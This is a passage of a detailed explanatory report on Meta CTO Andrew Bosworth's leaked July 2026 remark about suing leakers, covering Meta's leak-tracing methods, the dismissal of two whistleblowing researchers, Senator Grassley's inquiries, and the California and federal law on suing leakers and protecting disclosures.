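# The July 2026 leak of Meta's technology chief saying he would like to sue leakers

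## What Bosworth said, how it leaked, and what came before

In July 2026 Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Meta, told employees at an internal meeting that he would like to sue people who leak company information. A recording of the meeting then leaked. The remark came at a tense time inside Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The company had cut about 8,000 jobs while spending heavily on artificial intelligence (AI), and it had recorded how employees used their computers in order to train AI models. In mid-July, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reported a lawsuit over those cuts.

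The account of the meeting comes from a single outlet. IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers* (2026), published on 16 July, says the meeting was one of Bosworth's weekly internal meetings and the audio leaked "within days". If the outlet reported the leak promptly, the meeting probably took place in the first half of July.

IBTimes UK credits the release to a workers' advocacy group. This may be More Perfect Union, a pro-labor US media organization that had obtained an earlier Meta recording in the spring, but the description fits other groups too.

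The headline's words "he'd like to sue leakers" are a paraphrase of Bosworth, not a direct quotation. Taken at face value, they express a wish to sue. The headline mentions no defendant or legal claim, which a plan would need. A wish can still be a threat when a senior executive voices it to the people it concerns, particularly at a company that already fires employees for leaking. How threatening the remark was depends on details the paraphrase omits, such as his tone, any question he was answering, and what he said next.

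A lawsuit would go further than the 2025 warnings from Meta's leaders, who had threatened to find leakers and fire them. The threat of dismissal does little to deter people who have already left or expect to lose their jobs anyway, and Meta had more of both after the spring of 2026. The company could still sue them. That may be why suing leakers appealed to Bosworth that summer, though this is a guess.

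IBTimes UK also reports in its subheading that Meta fires employees for sharing confidential information and "claims progress in catching leakers". This may describe the July meeting, but it closely resembles a remark Bosworth made seventeen months earlier. Heath (2025), in *Meta goes to war with leakers*, an article for the technology site The Verge, quoted him telling staff that Meta was "making progress on catching people". Either Bosworth repeated the claim in July 2026 or IBTimes UK included the old one as background, so the subheading is poor evidence that Meta had become better at finding leakers since then.

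The recording can show that Bosworth spoke certain words, but an advocacy group that releases a clip chooses where the clip starts and stops, and a joke or a qualification can fall outside it. The release also does not reveal who made the recording. An employee in the meeting could have held a phone to a speaker, or someone could have copied a file that Meta had stored. The difference matters to Meta because copying a file may leave a trace in its systems, while recording with a phone does not.

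In February 2025, Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold told The Verge that company policy forbids leaking internal information "no matter the intent". Slashdot's *Meta is Firing About 20 Employees For Leaking* reproduces his statement. Arnold was answering questions about earlier leaks, and the statement includes no threat to sue, but it makes clear that Meta would regard the release of the July recording as a breach of its rules.

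### Bosworth and the meetings

Bosworth, whom colleagues call Boz, has spent about two decades at the company. Meta's profile of him lists engineering posts covering photos, videos, the Timeline and privacy, among other products. He then ran the advertising and business group, where the company says annual revenue rose from $4 billion to $40 billion in five years. He also leads Meta's work on consumer hardware, including its Quest headsets and its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. He is a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve, in a unit of technology executives who advise the Army on modernization.

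By the summer of 2026 he had also become one of the main people explaining Meta's troubles to its staff. In June he told employees that morale was close to the worst he had seen in his time there, comparable to the aftermath of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. *Inside Meta, layoffs and AI shakeups have pushed morale to the edge* (Barth, 2026) reports these remarks, relying on Business Insider. Later that month, in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, he explained why Meta had paused the program that recorded employees' keystrokes, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. An employee who wanted outsiders to hear how Meta's leadership talked about these problems had good reason to record Bosworth.

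Bosworth's weekly meetings are separate from Meta's all-hands meetings, which are open to the whole company and where Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, speaks and takes questions. Both let staff hear from an executive directly, and the executive can speak more freely than in public as long as the audience keeps what it hears private.

By January 2025 Zuckerberg no longer expected his remarks to stay private. He told an all-hands meeting: "Everything I say leaks. And it sucks, right?" 404 Media, a technology news site, obtained the audio. He said he wanted to talk openly but that Meta was trying to build things, "not destroy value by talking about stuff that inevitably leaks". Meta had already changed the question session because of leaks. According to The Independent, it turned off comments during the live stream and skipped questions whose answers it thought would be "unproductive"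 if they leaked.

These changes controlled what executives said in the meeting but did nothing to stop a listener from recording it, and the complaint about leaks became public within a day. Bosworth addressed the matter in a post on Meta's internal version of Facebook and pointed staff to The Verge's story about the meeting. Fortune (2025) reported on 31 January that a memo warning that leakers could lose their jobs had also leaked.

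The following week, at a question session with employees, Bosworth complained of "a tremendous number of leaks" and said he did not want to "ruin the surprises" about how Meta was catching people. Heath obtained a recording and published the remarks that same week. The July 2026 episode was therefore at least the second time that Bosworth's warning to staff about leaks had leaked. He had reason to expect it and may even have spoken with outside listeners in mind, though nothing in the record shows this.

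The recipients had changed by 2026. The two recordings from early 2025 went to technology journalists. In May 2026, Harvey (2026) reported in *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* that More Perfect Union had obtained audio of Zuckerberg explaining to an all-hands meeting why Meta monitored its workers. The July recording also came out through a pro-worker group. Two cases are too few to call a trend, and other recordings may have taken other routes. But an organization that campaigns for workers wants to use such audio in a dispute with the employer, whereas a reporter may want news of unreleased products. Meta may therefore see the leak less as gossip and more as opposition.

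### Leakers and whistleblowers

In this report, a leaker is someone who passes internal company information to outsiders without permission, whatever the motive. A leaker can also be a whistleblower, which means someone who reports suspected wrongdoing. The law may protect whistleblowers, depending on what they report and to whom.

Meta's policy uses only the first idea. TechRadar's *Meta says it has fired several employees for leaking internal data* quotes the same rule that Arnold gave The Verge, which applies regardless of intent. An employee who sends a product plan to a gadget blog breaks it, and so does one who sends evidence of harm to a reporter. The rule is understandable, since employers cannot easily check motives and almost any leaker can claim a good one. But a company rule does not decide whether the law protects a disclosure.

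People who took documents from Meta and shared them were crucial to the cases that US attorneys general brought against the company, according to Hughes (2026), who calls them whistleblowers in *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*. By Meta's definition, any of them who shared confidential documents without permission while employed there was also a leaker.

Bosworth's choice of word had already drawn attention in Washington. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published a letter to Meta about retaliation against whistleblowers. The letter cites Heath's article and Bosworth's comments in it, and relays a complaint that the company maligns whistleblowers by calling them "leakers". The complaint is one side's account, and Bosworth's line about "catching people" neither mentions whistleblowers nor exempts them. His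 July remark leaves the same doubt, and an employee thinking of going to a regulator could reasonably wonder whether Bosworth would want to sue them too.

Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a critical book about the company, concerns a contract rather than leaking. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that she had sued to escape an order that bars her from criticizing Meta or promoting the book. Meta says the book is full of false claims. Although her supporters can call her a whistleblower, Meta's case against her concerns a promise not to criticize the company, which she made in a non-disparagement agreement when she took a severance payment. An employee who records a meeting may not have made such a promise.

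On the known facts, the person who passed on the July recording was a leaker, and the case for whistleblower protection looks weak. An executive's wish to sue is not obviously wrongdoing, and an advocacy group is not a public authority. The case would be stronger if the recording also captured a threat against people who report to regulators. Labor law separately protects employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they expose a crime.

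### Timeline, January 2025 to July 2026

- **30 January 2025:** Zuckerberg complains about leaks at an all-hands meeting, and 404 Media obtains the audio.
- **31 January 2025:** Fortune reports that a memo threatening to fire leakers has itself leaked.
- **Early February 2025:** Bosworth tells staff that Meta is making progress on catching leakers.
- **7 February 2025:** The Verge publishes Heath's account of that session, drawn from a leaked recording.
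- **27 February 2025:** Meta confirms that it has fired roughly 20 employees for leaking.
- **April 2026:** Zuckerberg discusses the employee-tracking program at a company meeting, by the third-hand dating in tbreak's *Zuckerberg reportedly admits Meta’s AI push is falling short*.
- **May 2026:** Meta carries out the job cuts.
- **21 May 2026:** Harvey reports that More Perfect Union has obtained audio of Zuckerberg explaining the tracking.
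- **June 2026:** Bosworth tells employees that morale is close to the worst he has seen at the company.
- **Late June 2026:** Bosworth records the interview in which he explains the pause in the tracking program.
- **26 June 2026:** Fortune reports Wynn-Williams's lawsuit over the order that restricts her from criticizing Meta.
- **July 2026, probably the first half:** Bosworth tells a weekly internal meeting that he would like to sue leakers, and the audio leaks within days.
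- **15 July 2026:** Ortutay and Olson report that 26 employees have sued over AI's alleged role in the job cuts.
- **16 July 2026:** IBTimes UK reports Bosworth's remark and the leaked recording.

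## How Meta looks for leakers

Meta tries to limit what can leak, traces what does, investigates the people it suspects and fires those it holds responsible. It shares few details about its methods, which outsiders know mostly from leaked memos, job postings, short press statements and accusations by former employees.

### Prevention

Until early 2025, employees voted on questions for Zuckerberg before an all-hands meeting, and he took the most popular ones. Meta changed this for the meeting on 30 January 2025, where he complained that everything he says leaks. Quartz, relying on the New York Times, reports that Meta eliminated the old process, but 404 Media, which had the audio, describes a "poll" in which employees still voted on questions beforehand, so that the meeting could cover "main themes" without direct questions. TechSpot adds that employees could no longer see how the questions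 ranked. These accounts are compatible if Meta kept collecting votes but hid the results.

Hiding the ranking makes it easier for executives to avoid popular questions. If Zuckerberg skips the question with the most votes, such as one about job cuts, only the people who run the meeting know.

The new format gave leakers less that a competitor or reporter could use. According to 404 Media, Zuckerberg spent much of the hour repeating things he had already said in public. Employees heard less too, and many disliked the change. After the leak, Bosworth wrote to an internal group called "Let's Fix Meta" that he had seen the angry and sad reactions to the new format and shared "a sense of loss about it", but he thought the leak made clear that "it was the right call". Heath quotes the post in *Meta warns that it will fire leakers in leaked memo*. Bosworth's reasoning works if the format was meant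 to limit the damage from leaks Meta could not stop, but not if it was meant to stop them, since the meeting leaked anyway.

The same day, Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, sent the memo threatening to fire leakers. He argued that leaks demoralize teams and waste time that people could spend on products. According to *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel* (Pringle, 2025), someone promptly shared the memo with The Verge.

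At least one person who read the threat thought leaking it was worth the risk, probably with good reason. A memo to all staff goes to so many people that having a copy doesn't identify the leaker, unless the company has marked each copy differently. That leak doesn't prove that the threat failed, because nobody can count the employees who read it and kept quiet.

Rosen also wrote that Meta had recently "terminated relationships with employees" who leaked information and "exfiltrated sensitive documents", meaning they copied files out of the company. So Meta was already firing people over leaks before the dismissals it announced that February. In the memo, Rosen treats copying files and talking to a reporter as much the same offense, though copying is far easier to trace.

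### Tracing documents

The most detailed description of Meta's tracing tools comes from lawyers for Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, two researchers whom Meta had dismissed. The lawyers described the tools in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 1 July 2026, and Grassley (2026) attached that letter to one of his own. The lawyers' claims about Meta's systems are allegations, though large companies commonly use both of the main tools they describe.

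One is the access log, a record of which employee opened which file and when. The lawyers say that Meta stores this information under a unique identifier for each employee. To use the log, an investigator only needs to identify the leaked file, either from its title or by matching a quotation to it. The log then lists everyone who opened the file, and the investigator can rule out those who first opened it after the leak.

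The other tool is the document watermark, a visible or hidden mark, unique to each reader, that shows whose copy leaked. According to the lawyers, Meta put employee-specific codes on documents, and each code revealed who had opened the document and when. A watermark can therefore identify one person, while an access log gives a list. But the investigator has to see the leaked copy or a good image of it. If a reporter paraphrases a document and never shows it to Meta, the watermark is useless, though the access log still works.

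Neither tool proves that the employee it points to gave the file to an outsider. A colleague may have used the employee's unlocked computer, or the employee may have sent the file to a coworker who then leaked it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company with 70,000 employees learns that three of its files have reached the same reporter. An investigator pulls the access log for each file and lists only the people who appear in all three. These numbers are invented.

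| Leaked file | Employees who opened it | Employees left after this step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product plan | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Budget | 300 | 45 |
| Research memo | 90 | 4 |

Even the shortest list has 90 names, too many to identify the leaker, but only four people are on all three. If employees opened files at random, about five people would have opened both the product plan and the budget (1,200 × 300 ÷ 70,000), and fewer than 0.01 would be expected to have opened all three files. The real overlap is larger because people who work on the same project read the same files. The four probably work in the same part of the organization, so the investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a watermark or the times when each person opened the files.

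The method assumes that one person leaked all three files and opened each under their own account. If two employees leaked separately, the method may exclude both and leave four innocent people on the list. A manager whose job involves reading everything will appear on almost every list. The four names are a reason to investigate further, but a company that fired all four would dismiss at least three people who had leaked nothing.

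Leaks from meetings are much harder to trace. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg Threatens to Fire Meta Leakers, Says (Leaked) Meta Memo* put the audience of the January 2025 all-hands at more than 70,000 employees, which probably counts everyone Meta invited. Suppose the invented company also had three leaked meetings, attended by 50,000, 45,000 and 48,000 people. At least 3,000 people must have attended all three. If attending one meeting had no bearing on attending another, the number would be about 22,000.

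The leaker may not be on the attendance list, since they could have listened at a colleague's desk. An ordinary recording also has no mark that differs between listeners. A company could alter the sound slightly for each listener, but nothing public indicates that Meta does.

Bosworth made his July 2026 remark about suing leakers at one of his weekly meetings, which may have smaller audiences than an all-hands meeting. Meta has not published attendance figures. If only a few hundred people attend, a series of leaks from these meetings could narrow the list of suspects considerably, though a single leak would not.

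### The investigators

In March 2025, Gazetteer SF's *Meta is assembling a new team to hunt down leakers* drew on recent job postings to describe a group known internally as "Insider Trust". One posting was for a security detection engineer who would improve Meta's tools for detecting "malicious activities", "hunt for insider threats", and carry out complex internal investigations with the human resources and legal departments.

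Gazetteer SF called this surveillance, which is a fair reading of the postings, though they show only what Meta wanted to build. Security teams also use "insider threat" for employees who steal user data or spy for a competitor, and Meta would have reason to look for those people even if nobody spoke to the press. Gazetteer SF inferred the link to leaks, which is reasonable given the timing, and Meta did not respond to its request for comment. The lawyers for DeFriez and Sevedge cite the same article, and Grassley repeats it from them, so all three accounts of the team rely on one set of postings.

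An account by Riley Berton, a former staff software engineer, suggests what Meta's tools can detect. Berton said on LinkedIn that Meta fired him for forwarding his wife an internal post by Zuckerberg. The post, dated 14 January 2025, was about stricter performance reviews, and Business Insider and The Verge had already reported on it. HRKatha's *Former Meta employee fired for sharing public information with his wife* (2025) relays his account, while NDTV's *Meta Employee Says He Was Fired For Sharing Already Public Info* reports that he shared only part of the post.

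Berton said he would have kept his job if his wife had read the post over his shoulder or photographed it. If he is right, Meta was detecting text as it left company systems; a log cannot record a person looking at a screen. He also claimed that Meta had fired people for copying internal posts into personal notes apps that later synced to cloud storage. Saving a post for oneself is not a leak, even if it breaks a security rule, but detection software may barely distinguish it from forwarding the post to a spouse, which is a leak.

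### Punishment

Meta announced its best-known dismissals for leaking on Thursday 27 February 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information*). Its spokesperson said an investigation had led it to fire "roughly 20" employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and added, "we expect there will be more". That was about one employee in 3,500, if the workforce was close to 70,000.

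Heath noted in *Meta is firing about 20 employees for leaking information* that the company did not identify the employees, what they had leaked or who had received it. It is therefore unclear whether Meta had caught anyone who recorded a meeting, or only people who had copied documents. People who copy documents are easier to trace, and the statement is consistent with Meta catching them and missing other leakers. Its wording could also cover cases like Berton's, in which the outsider was a family member.

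Berton claimed that Meta had fired hundreds of people for similar reasons. His figure does not necessarily contradict Meta's, since the company counted the results of one investigation and he gave no period. But the only source for his figure is Berton himself, who had just lost his job. He also said that Meta dismissed him one day before he was due a performance bonus, despite a rating of "Exceeds Expectations", and suggested that money might have been the motive. HRKatha reported that Meta had not publicly commented.

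Meta expected more firings but has published no later total. IBTimes UK mentions firings without dating them, so its report does not establish that Meta dismissed anyone for leaking in 2026. The documented 2026 dismissals that former employees describe as punishment for disclosing information are those of DeFriez and Sevedge. Lawyers for both say Meta is using a reorganization as an excuse.

### The DeFriez and Sevedge case

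Both men joined Meta in 2022 as user-experience researchers, who study how people use a product. DeFriez worked mainly on virtual reality and Sevedge on wearable devices. On 14 May 2025 they and four former employees submitted a disclosure to Congress about dangers to users, especially children. DeFriez and Sevedge used the pseudonyms "Charlie" and "Delta" and supplied sworn statements and many internal documents.

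Whistleblower Aid (2025), a legal organization that represents the six, announced that they had also gone to two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. The six accused Meta of deleting or doctoring research that showed children encountering sexual harassment and violence in its products. Meta's spokesperson Dani Lever replied that the claims relied on a few examples, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Lever's reply, from September 2025, concerned child safety and did not address the later allegation that Meta retaliated against the two men.

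Lawyers for Charlie and Delta allege that Meta worked out who the two men were and fired them for cooperating with the Senate. The letter includes no Meta document that connects either man to his pseudonym. The lawyers base their argument on the clues Meta had and the tools it could use to follow them up.

Some of the clues to who had leaked required no special technology. The Committee had published the two statements, which described the men's roles and the concerns they had raised inside the company. In September 2025, The Washington Post also quoted an internal message that someone had sent to DeFriez personally in 2023, and gave Meta the original document when asking for comment. Because the message was private, the sender and DeFriez were the first likely sources to consider.

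The lawyers say that Meta also learned the titles of documents the men had given to the Committee, and that at least one of these carried a watermark code. Meta could then have looked up who had recently opened the documents. If the lawyers are right, the Committee helped to expose its own sources by naming the documents in its questions to Meta.

The lawyers also allege that Meta could remotely access the cameras on employees' computers "to spy on suspected whistleblowers". This is the most alarming and least supported claim in the letter. The lawyers cite no source for it and do not say that Meta watched either man this way. A company that controls the software on its laptops may well be able to turn on their cameras, but that does not show that Meta has done so.

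Meta's separate program for recording employees' computer use, the Model Capability Initiative, cannot be how the company first came to suspect DeFriez. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) dates its launch to April 2026, after he had left.

According to the lawyers, DeFriez's trouble at work began before anyone at Meta is known to have linked him to the disclosure. When The Washington Post's story came out, he shared it on Meta's internal platform, and human resources quickly deleted his post. He complained to his manager, who told him that human resources had apparently been monitoring him for seven months because of his complaints about the censorship of employees' communications. DeFriez then took medical leave. When he returned in early January 2026, his manager told him to stop working, and on 13 January Meta gave him notice, effective 20 March. The company later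 told him it had eliminated his role in a reorganization. To his knowledge, nobody else on his team lost their job.

Those seven months complicate the lawyers' case. If the conversation with the manager took place in September or October 2025, the monitoring began in February or March, before the disclosure to Congress in May. Meta would then have been watching DeFriez as an internal critic before he became a source for the Senate. It may still have dismissed him because of the disclosure, but the earlier friction could also have led to his dismissal.

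Sevedge lost his job on 20 May 2026, the day he was due to travel for a research project. The lawyers say that his supervisor did not know in advance and that Sevedge, too, was the only person on his team whom Meta dismissed at the time. But Meta cut roughly 8,000 jobs that month, and a round of cuts that large can take one person from a team and surprise that person's supervisor. The lawyers answer that both men were high performers and that Meta had no legitimate business reason to choose them. Testing that claim would require Meta's records of how it chose whom to dismiss.

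The lawyers also describe Meta's attempts to identify the two men through the courts. In November 2025 the company asked Jason Sattizahn, a former colleague who had gone public, to identify them. He objected, and the court upheld his objection. In February 2026 Meta's lawyers cross-examined him in a case the state of New Mexico had brought against the company, and again tried to get him to confirm the identities of Charlie and Delta.

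These attempts support the claim that Meta wanted the names, though any company in litigation has ordinary reasons to identify anonymous witnesses against it. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that Meta had already found the answer in its logs. Meta had given DeFriez notice by February. Perhaps the company had a strong suspicion and wanted confirmation under oath. It is also possible that the managers who cut DeFriez's role did not know what its trial lawyers were looking for.

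A record of the searches that Meta's investigators ran would help to settle this. The allegation would be much stronger if, shortly before the decision to dismiss either man, someone looked up who had opened the documents named by the Committee. If nobody ran such a search, the lawyers would have to rely on the statements, the private message and the timing. Meta is the party most likely to hold that record.

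### Grassley's questions and Meta's answer

On 22 July 2026 Grassley wrote to Zuckerberg, Bosworth and the heads of Facebook and Instagram. The full list of six questions is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). In shortened form, he asked Meta to:

1. answer in full a letter he had sent in April 2025;
2. say whether it has a policy of retaliating against whistleblowers and, if not, explain the recent dismissals;
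3. say whether it has ever fired an employee for disclosing information to Congress and, if so, how many, whom and when;
4. address the accuracy of The Verge's February 2025 reporting, in particular Bosworth's claim that leaks make change less likely;
5. address each allegation by DeFriez and Sevedge;
6. address the allegations in Wynn-Williams's lawsuit, among them that Meta sent someone to watch her at a festival in Wales.

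In the third question, Grassley asks for facts that outsiders could check, but Meta could truthfully answer "none" if it maintains that every such employee left for another reason. Only the fifth question covers the logs, watermarks and cameras, and only as part of a general request to address every allegation. Grassley did not ask who may search the access logs, or whether Meta had searched them for the documents his Committee named. He also did not mention Bosworth's wish to sue leakers, which IBTimes UK had reported six days earlier.

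He set a deadline of 5 August in the signed letter, but the version on the Committee's website has 4 August. As of early December 2026, no public reply from Meta is known, nor any finding by the Committee on the two dismissals. Meta may have replied privately.

In an April 2025 letter, Grassley (2025) pressed Meta to let employees make protected disclosures without illegal restrictions or bullying. He also asked how many requests the company had received from employees who wanted to give information to Congress or federal authorities. Fifteen months later, he wrote that Meta had still not fully responded.

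## What Meta would need to sue a leaker

To win a lawsuit against a leaker, Meta would have to name a defendant, identify a contract or law that the person broke, and persuade a court that the person more likely than not broke it. For most claims, it would also have to prove a loss. Meta can dismiss an employee on suspicion alone, because California, where it has its headquarters, generally lets employers dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal.

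In the leaked July 2026 recording, Bosworth said he would like to sue leakers. Meta could try to sue over the leak for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets or unlawful recording. California law would probably govern a claim against anyone employed there, though Meta has staff in many other places.

### Breach of a confidentiality agreement

Technology companies usually have employees sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and Meta almost certainly does. To sue successfully over a breach in California, a company has to show that the contract existed, that the company met its own obligations under it, that the employee broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. If Meta could prove who passed on the recording, the loss would probably be the only part that was hard to prove.

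California's Civil Code allows contract damages only if they are "clearly ascertainable in both their nature and origin". Meta's loss from outsiders learning that its technology chief would like to sue leakers is much harder to identify than the loss from a leaked product plan, which might reduce sales or help a rival. The remark may have hurt morale, but the employees at the meeting heard it from Bosworth himself, not through the leak. Meta could claim the cost of its investigation, although it would have paid most of its investigators' salaries anyway.

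If Meta cannot prove a loss, a court can award it a token sum. California does not allow punitive damages for a simple breach of contract. A court could order the leaker to return any copies and keep quiet in future, but that would not retrieve a clip that an advocacy group had already published.

Some contracts get around this problem by fixing a sum in advance for each breach, which lawyers call liquidated damages. In most California contracts, such a clause is valid unless the person who broke the contract shows that it was unreasonable when it was agreed. The California Supreme Court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that the sum is an unenforceable penalty unless it bears a reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have expected. A leaker could argue that a flat charge for every leak is a penalty, because it would be the same for a chip design as for an executive's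 complaint.

The employee's best defense may be that the law bars employers from demanding silence on the subject. Whether that defense applies depends on what leaked and who received it.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Both the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and California's statute use roughly this definition. The owner must also show misappropriation, for example that the defendant disclosed the secret despite knowing of a duty to keep it.

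The remedies are stronger than those for breach of contract. A court can award the owner's loss and the defendant's gain, or set a reasonable royalty if neither can be proved. Under the federal act, it can also award up to twice that amount in additional damages if the defendant acted willfully and maliciously.

Bosworth's remark almost certainly doesn't meet the definition of a trade secret. A competitor couldn't profit from knowing that he wants to sue leakers, and Meta had told the press in February 2025 that it was firing them. Meta would have a somewhat better argument if he had explained in detail how it traces leaks, since such methods work best when employees don't know them. Plans for an unreleased headset, discussed in the same meeting, could easily qualify. But Meta would have to show that the leaker disclosed those plans, and the reports of the July recording mention none.

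A company that sues under California's trade secret law must identify the secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence about it from the other side. Meta's lawyers would have to write down what was secret about the remark. If a court found that Meta had brought the claim in bad faith, it could order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

### A secret recording and a copied file

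Section 632 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without the consent of all participants. A related section lets an injured person sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater. The person does not have to prove any loss, so this claim avoids the problem that weakens the other two. The sum is tiny for Meta and would not cover the cost of the case, but a company that wants to frighten leakers may not care.

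Meta and the employee would dispute whether the meeting was confidential. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Meta could argue that only employees could attend and that its rules forbid leaks. The employee could point to Zuckerberg's complaint about leaks and to Bosworth's own leaked warning of February 2025. Bosworth would find it harder to claim surprise after that earlier leak, though a court might distinguish knowing that a leak is possible from expecting one.

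Meta's own recording practices could also matter, because the statute excludes communications whose participants may reasonably expect to be recorded. If Meta openly recorded Bosworth's weekly meetings for staff who missed them, everyone present expected a recording, though not the one that was leaked.

Location also complicates the claim. New York lets a person record a conversation they are part of. But in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to calls with California clients that a brokerage firm's Georgia office had recorded. An employee who recorded Bosworth from New York might therefore still face a California claim if he was speaking in California. It is also unclear whether a large internal broadcast counts as a conversation the listener is "part of."

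If the leaker instead copied Meta's file, section 632 does not apply, because Meta made the recording. The company would turn to computer misuse laws. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break the federal law by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though he did so for a bribe. An employee entitled to open the recording is in a similar position, so the federal law is less useful to Meta than it looks. California's Penal Code section 502 goes further and covers people who knowingly take or copy data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a federal appeals court interpreted it to cover people who misused valid logins.

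An employee who records audio by holding a phone to a speaker runs more risk of liability under section 632 than one who copies a file, though a copied file is easier to trace. The method makes little difference to contract and trade secret claims.

### The employee's protections

Most of the laws that protect employees who disclose information depend on whom they told.

| Law | Whom the employee may tell | What the disclosure must concern |
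|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Coworkers, unions, the press or the public | Pay or working conditions, as part of joint action |
| California Labor Code section 232.5 | Anyone | Working conditions, but not trade secrets or other proprietary information |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | A government agency, an investigating public body, a supervisor or an internal investigator | A violation of law that the employee has reasonable cause to suspect |
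| Federal trade-secret immunity | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or an internal investigator | A catastrophic risk from frontier AI, or a breach of SB 53 |

Giving the July recording to an advocacy group rules out the last three laws, at least for that disclosure. The first two remain.

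The National Labor Relations Act protects concerted activity, meaning joint action by employees over pay or working conditions. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court confirmed that this protection covers appeals to people outside the company. An employee who leaked the recording to help coworkers organize against the threat of lawsuits would have a fair argument that the act protected the leak. That argument would be weak for someone who acted alone out of anger at Bosworth, because the activity has to involve other employees or at least try to involve them. The act excludes supervisors, so it would not protect a manager who leaked the recording, even to help coworkers organize.

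Bosworth's remark could itself violate the act. An employer may not threaten employees for protected activity, and discussing layoffs or monitoring with outsiders can be protected. A threat aimed only at people who leak product plans would be lawful, but "leakers" in the published paraphrase could also include employees who discuss layoffs or monitoring. An employee would have six months from the remark, until some time in January 2027, to complain to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act.

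If Meta sued an employee over protected activity, the Board could treat the suit as a violation. But under *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), it can stop an ongoing suit of this kind only if the suit lacks a reasonable basis and the employer brought it to retaliate. How the Board judges employers' confidentiality rules changes with its membership. In *Stericycle* (2023), it set a strict standard for employers, but its majority has since changed.

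Section 232.5 is simpler because it also protects an employee who acted alone. It bars an employer from requiring silence about working conditions or punishing an employee for describing them. A threat to sue staff for talking is arguably a working condition. Meta would answer that the recording was proprietary information, which the section does not cover. That argument is stronger for a whole hour of internal discussion than for one remark about leakers. Section 232.5 also does not excuse a recording that breaks section 632, so an employee who described the remark in their own words would be safer than one who supplied the audio.

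The laws about reporting to officials matter more for other leaks. Section 1102.5 covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation, even if the employee is wrong, but it has an exception for trade secrets. The federal immunity partly makes up for that exception, since someone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official, solely to report a suspected violation, is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot collect the extra damages or legal fees that the federal act otherwise allows.

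SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a much smaller group. Its whistleblower section protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The danger must be severe, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The section would protect an engineer on such a team who warned the attorney general about a dangerous model, but not one who sent a journalist a recording about leakers.

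A defendant in a California state court can also use the state's "anti-SLAPP" law, which is meant to quickly end suits that target speech on public issues. Once the defendant shows that the suit arises from such speech, the company must produce enough evidence to show that it could win. If it can't, the court dismisses the claim and the company normally pays the defendant's legal fees. Early dismissal and repaid fees may help an employee sued by Meta more than a good argument that would take three years to reach a jury.

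### Publishers and their sources

Meta would have even more trouble suing the group that released the recording. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court considered a similar case. During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school district, someone secretly recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials. The leader of a local taxpayers' group opposed to the union found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to a radio host, who played it on air.

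The Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment protected both men even if they had reason to know the recording was illegal. They had played no part in making it and had obtained it lawfully, and it concerned a matter of public importance. An advocacy group that received Bosworth's words from an employee could make the same argument, but its position would be much weaker if it had asked the employee to make the recording.

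Two of the six justices wrote separately to endorse only a narrow rule, and stressed that one of the union officials had talked about blowing off people's front porches. Bosworth's remark involved no such threat of violence. The Court also left open whether it would protect someone who published trade secrets. The publisher would probably still win, because the remark was about suing employees at a company under scrutiny in Congress for how it treats whistleblowers.

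Meta might sue an unnamed leaker and use the case to demand the person's name from whoever published the recording. Apple tried this after two websites published details of an unreleased audio device in 2004. It filed a trade-secret suit against unknown defendants and sought the sites' records, including email held by one site's email provider.

In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked Apple's attempt to identify a leaker. Federal law on stored communications did not let Apple obtain the emails from the host through a civil subpoena. California's shield law, which protects journalists who refuse to name a source, covered the people who ran the websites. The court added that Apple had not done enough to find the leaker by other means, such as questioning its own employees under oath.

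An advocacy group that regularly publishes news could claim the same protection, though a group that only campaigns might find it harder to do so. Even if the publisher won completely, Meta could still try to identify the source from its own access logs.

### The claim against Sarah Wynn-Williams

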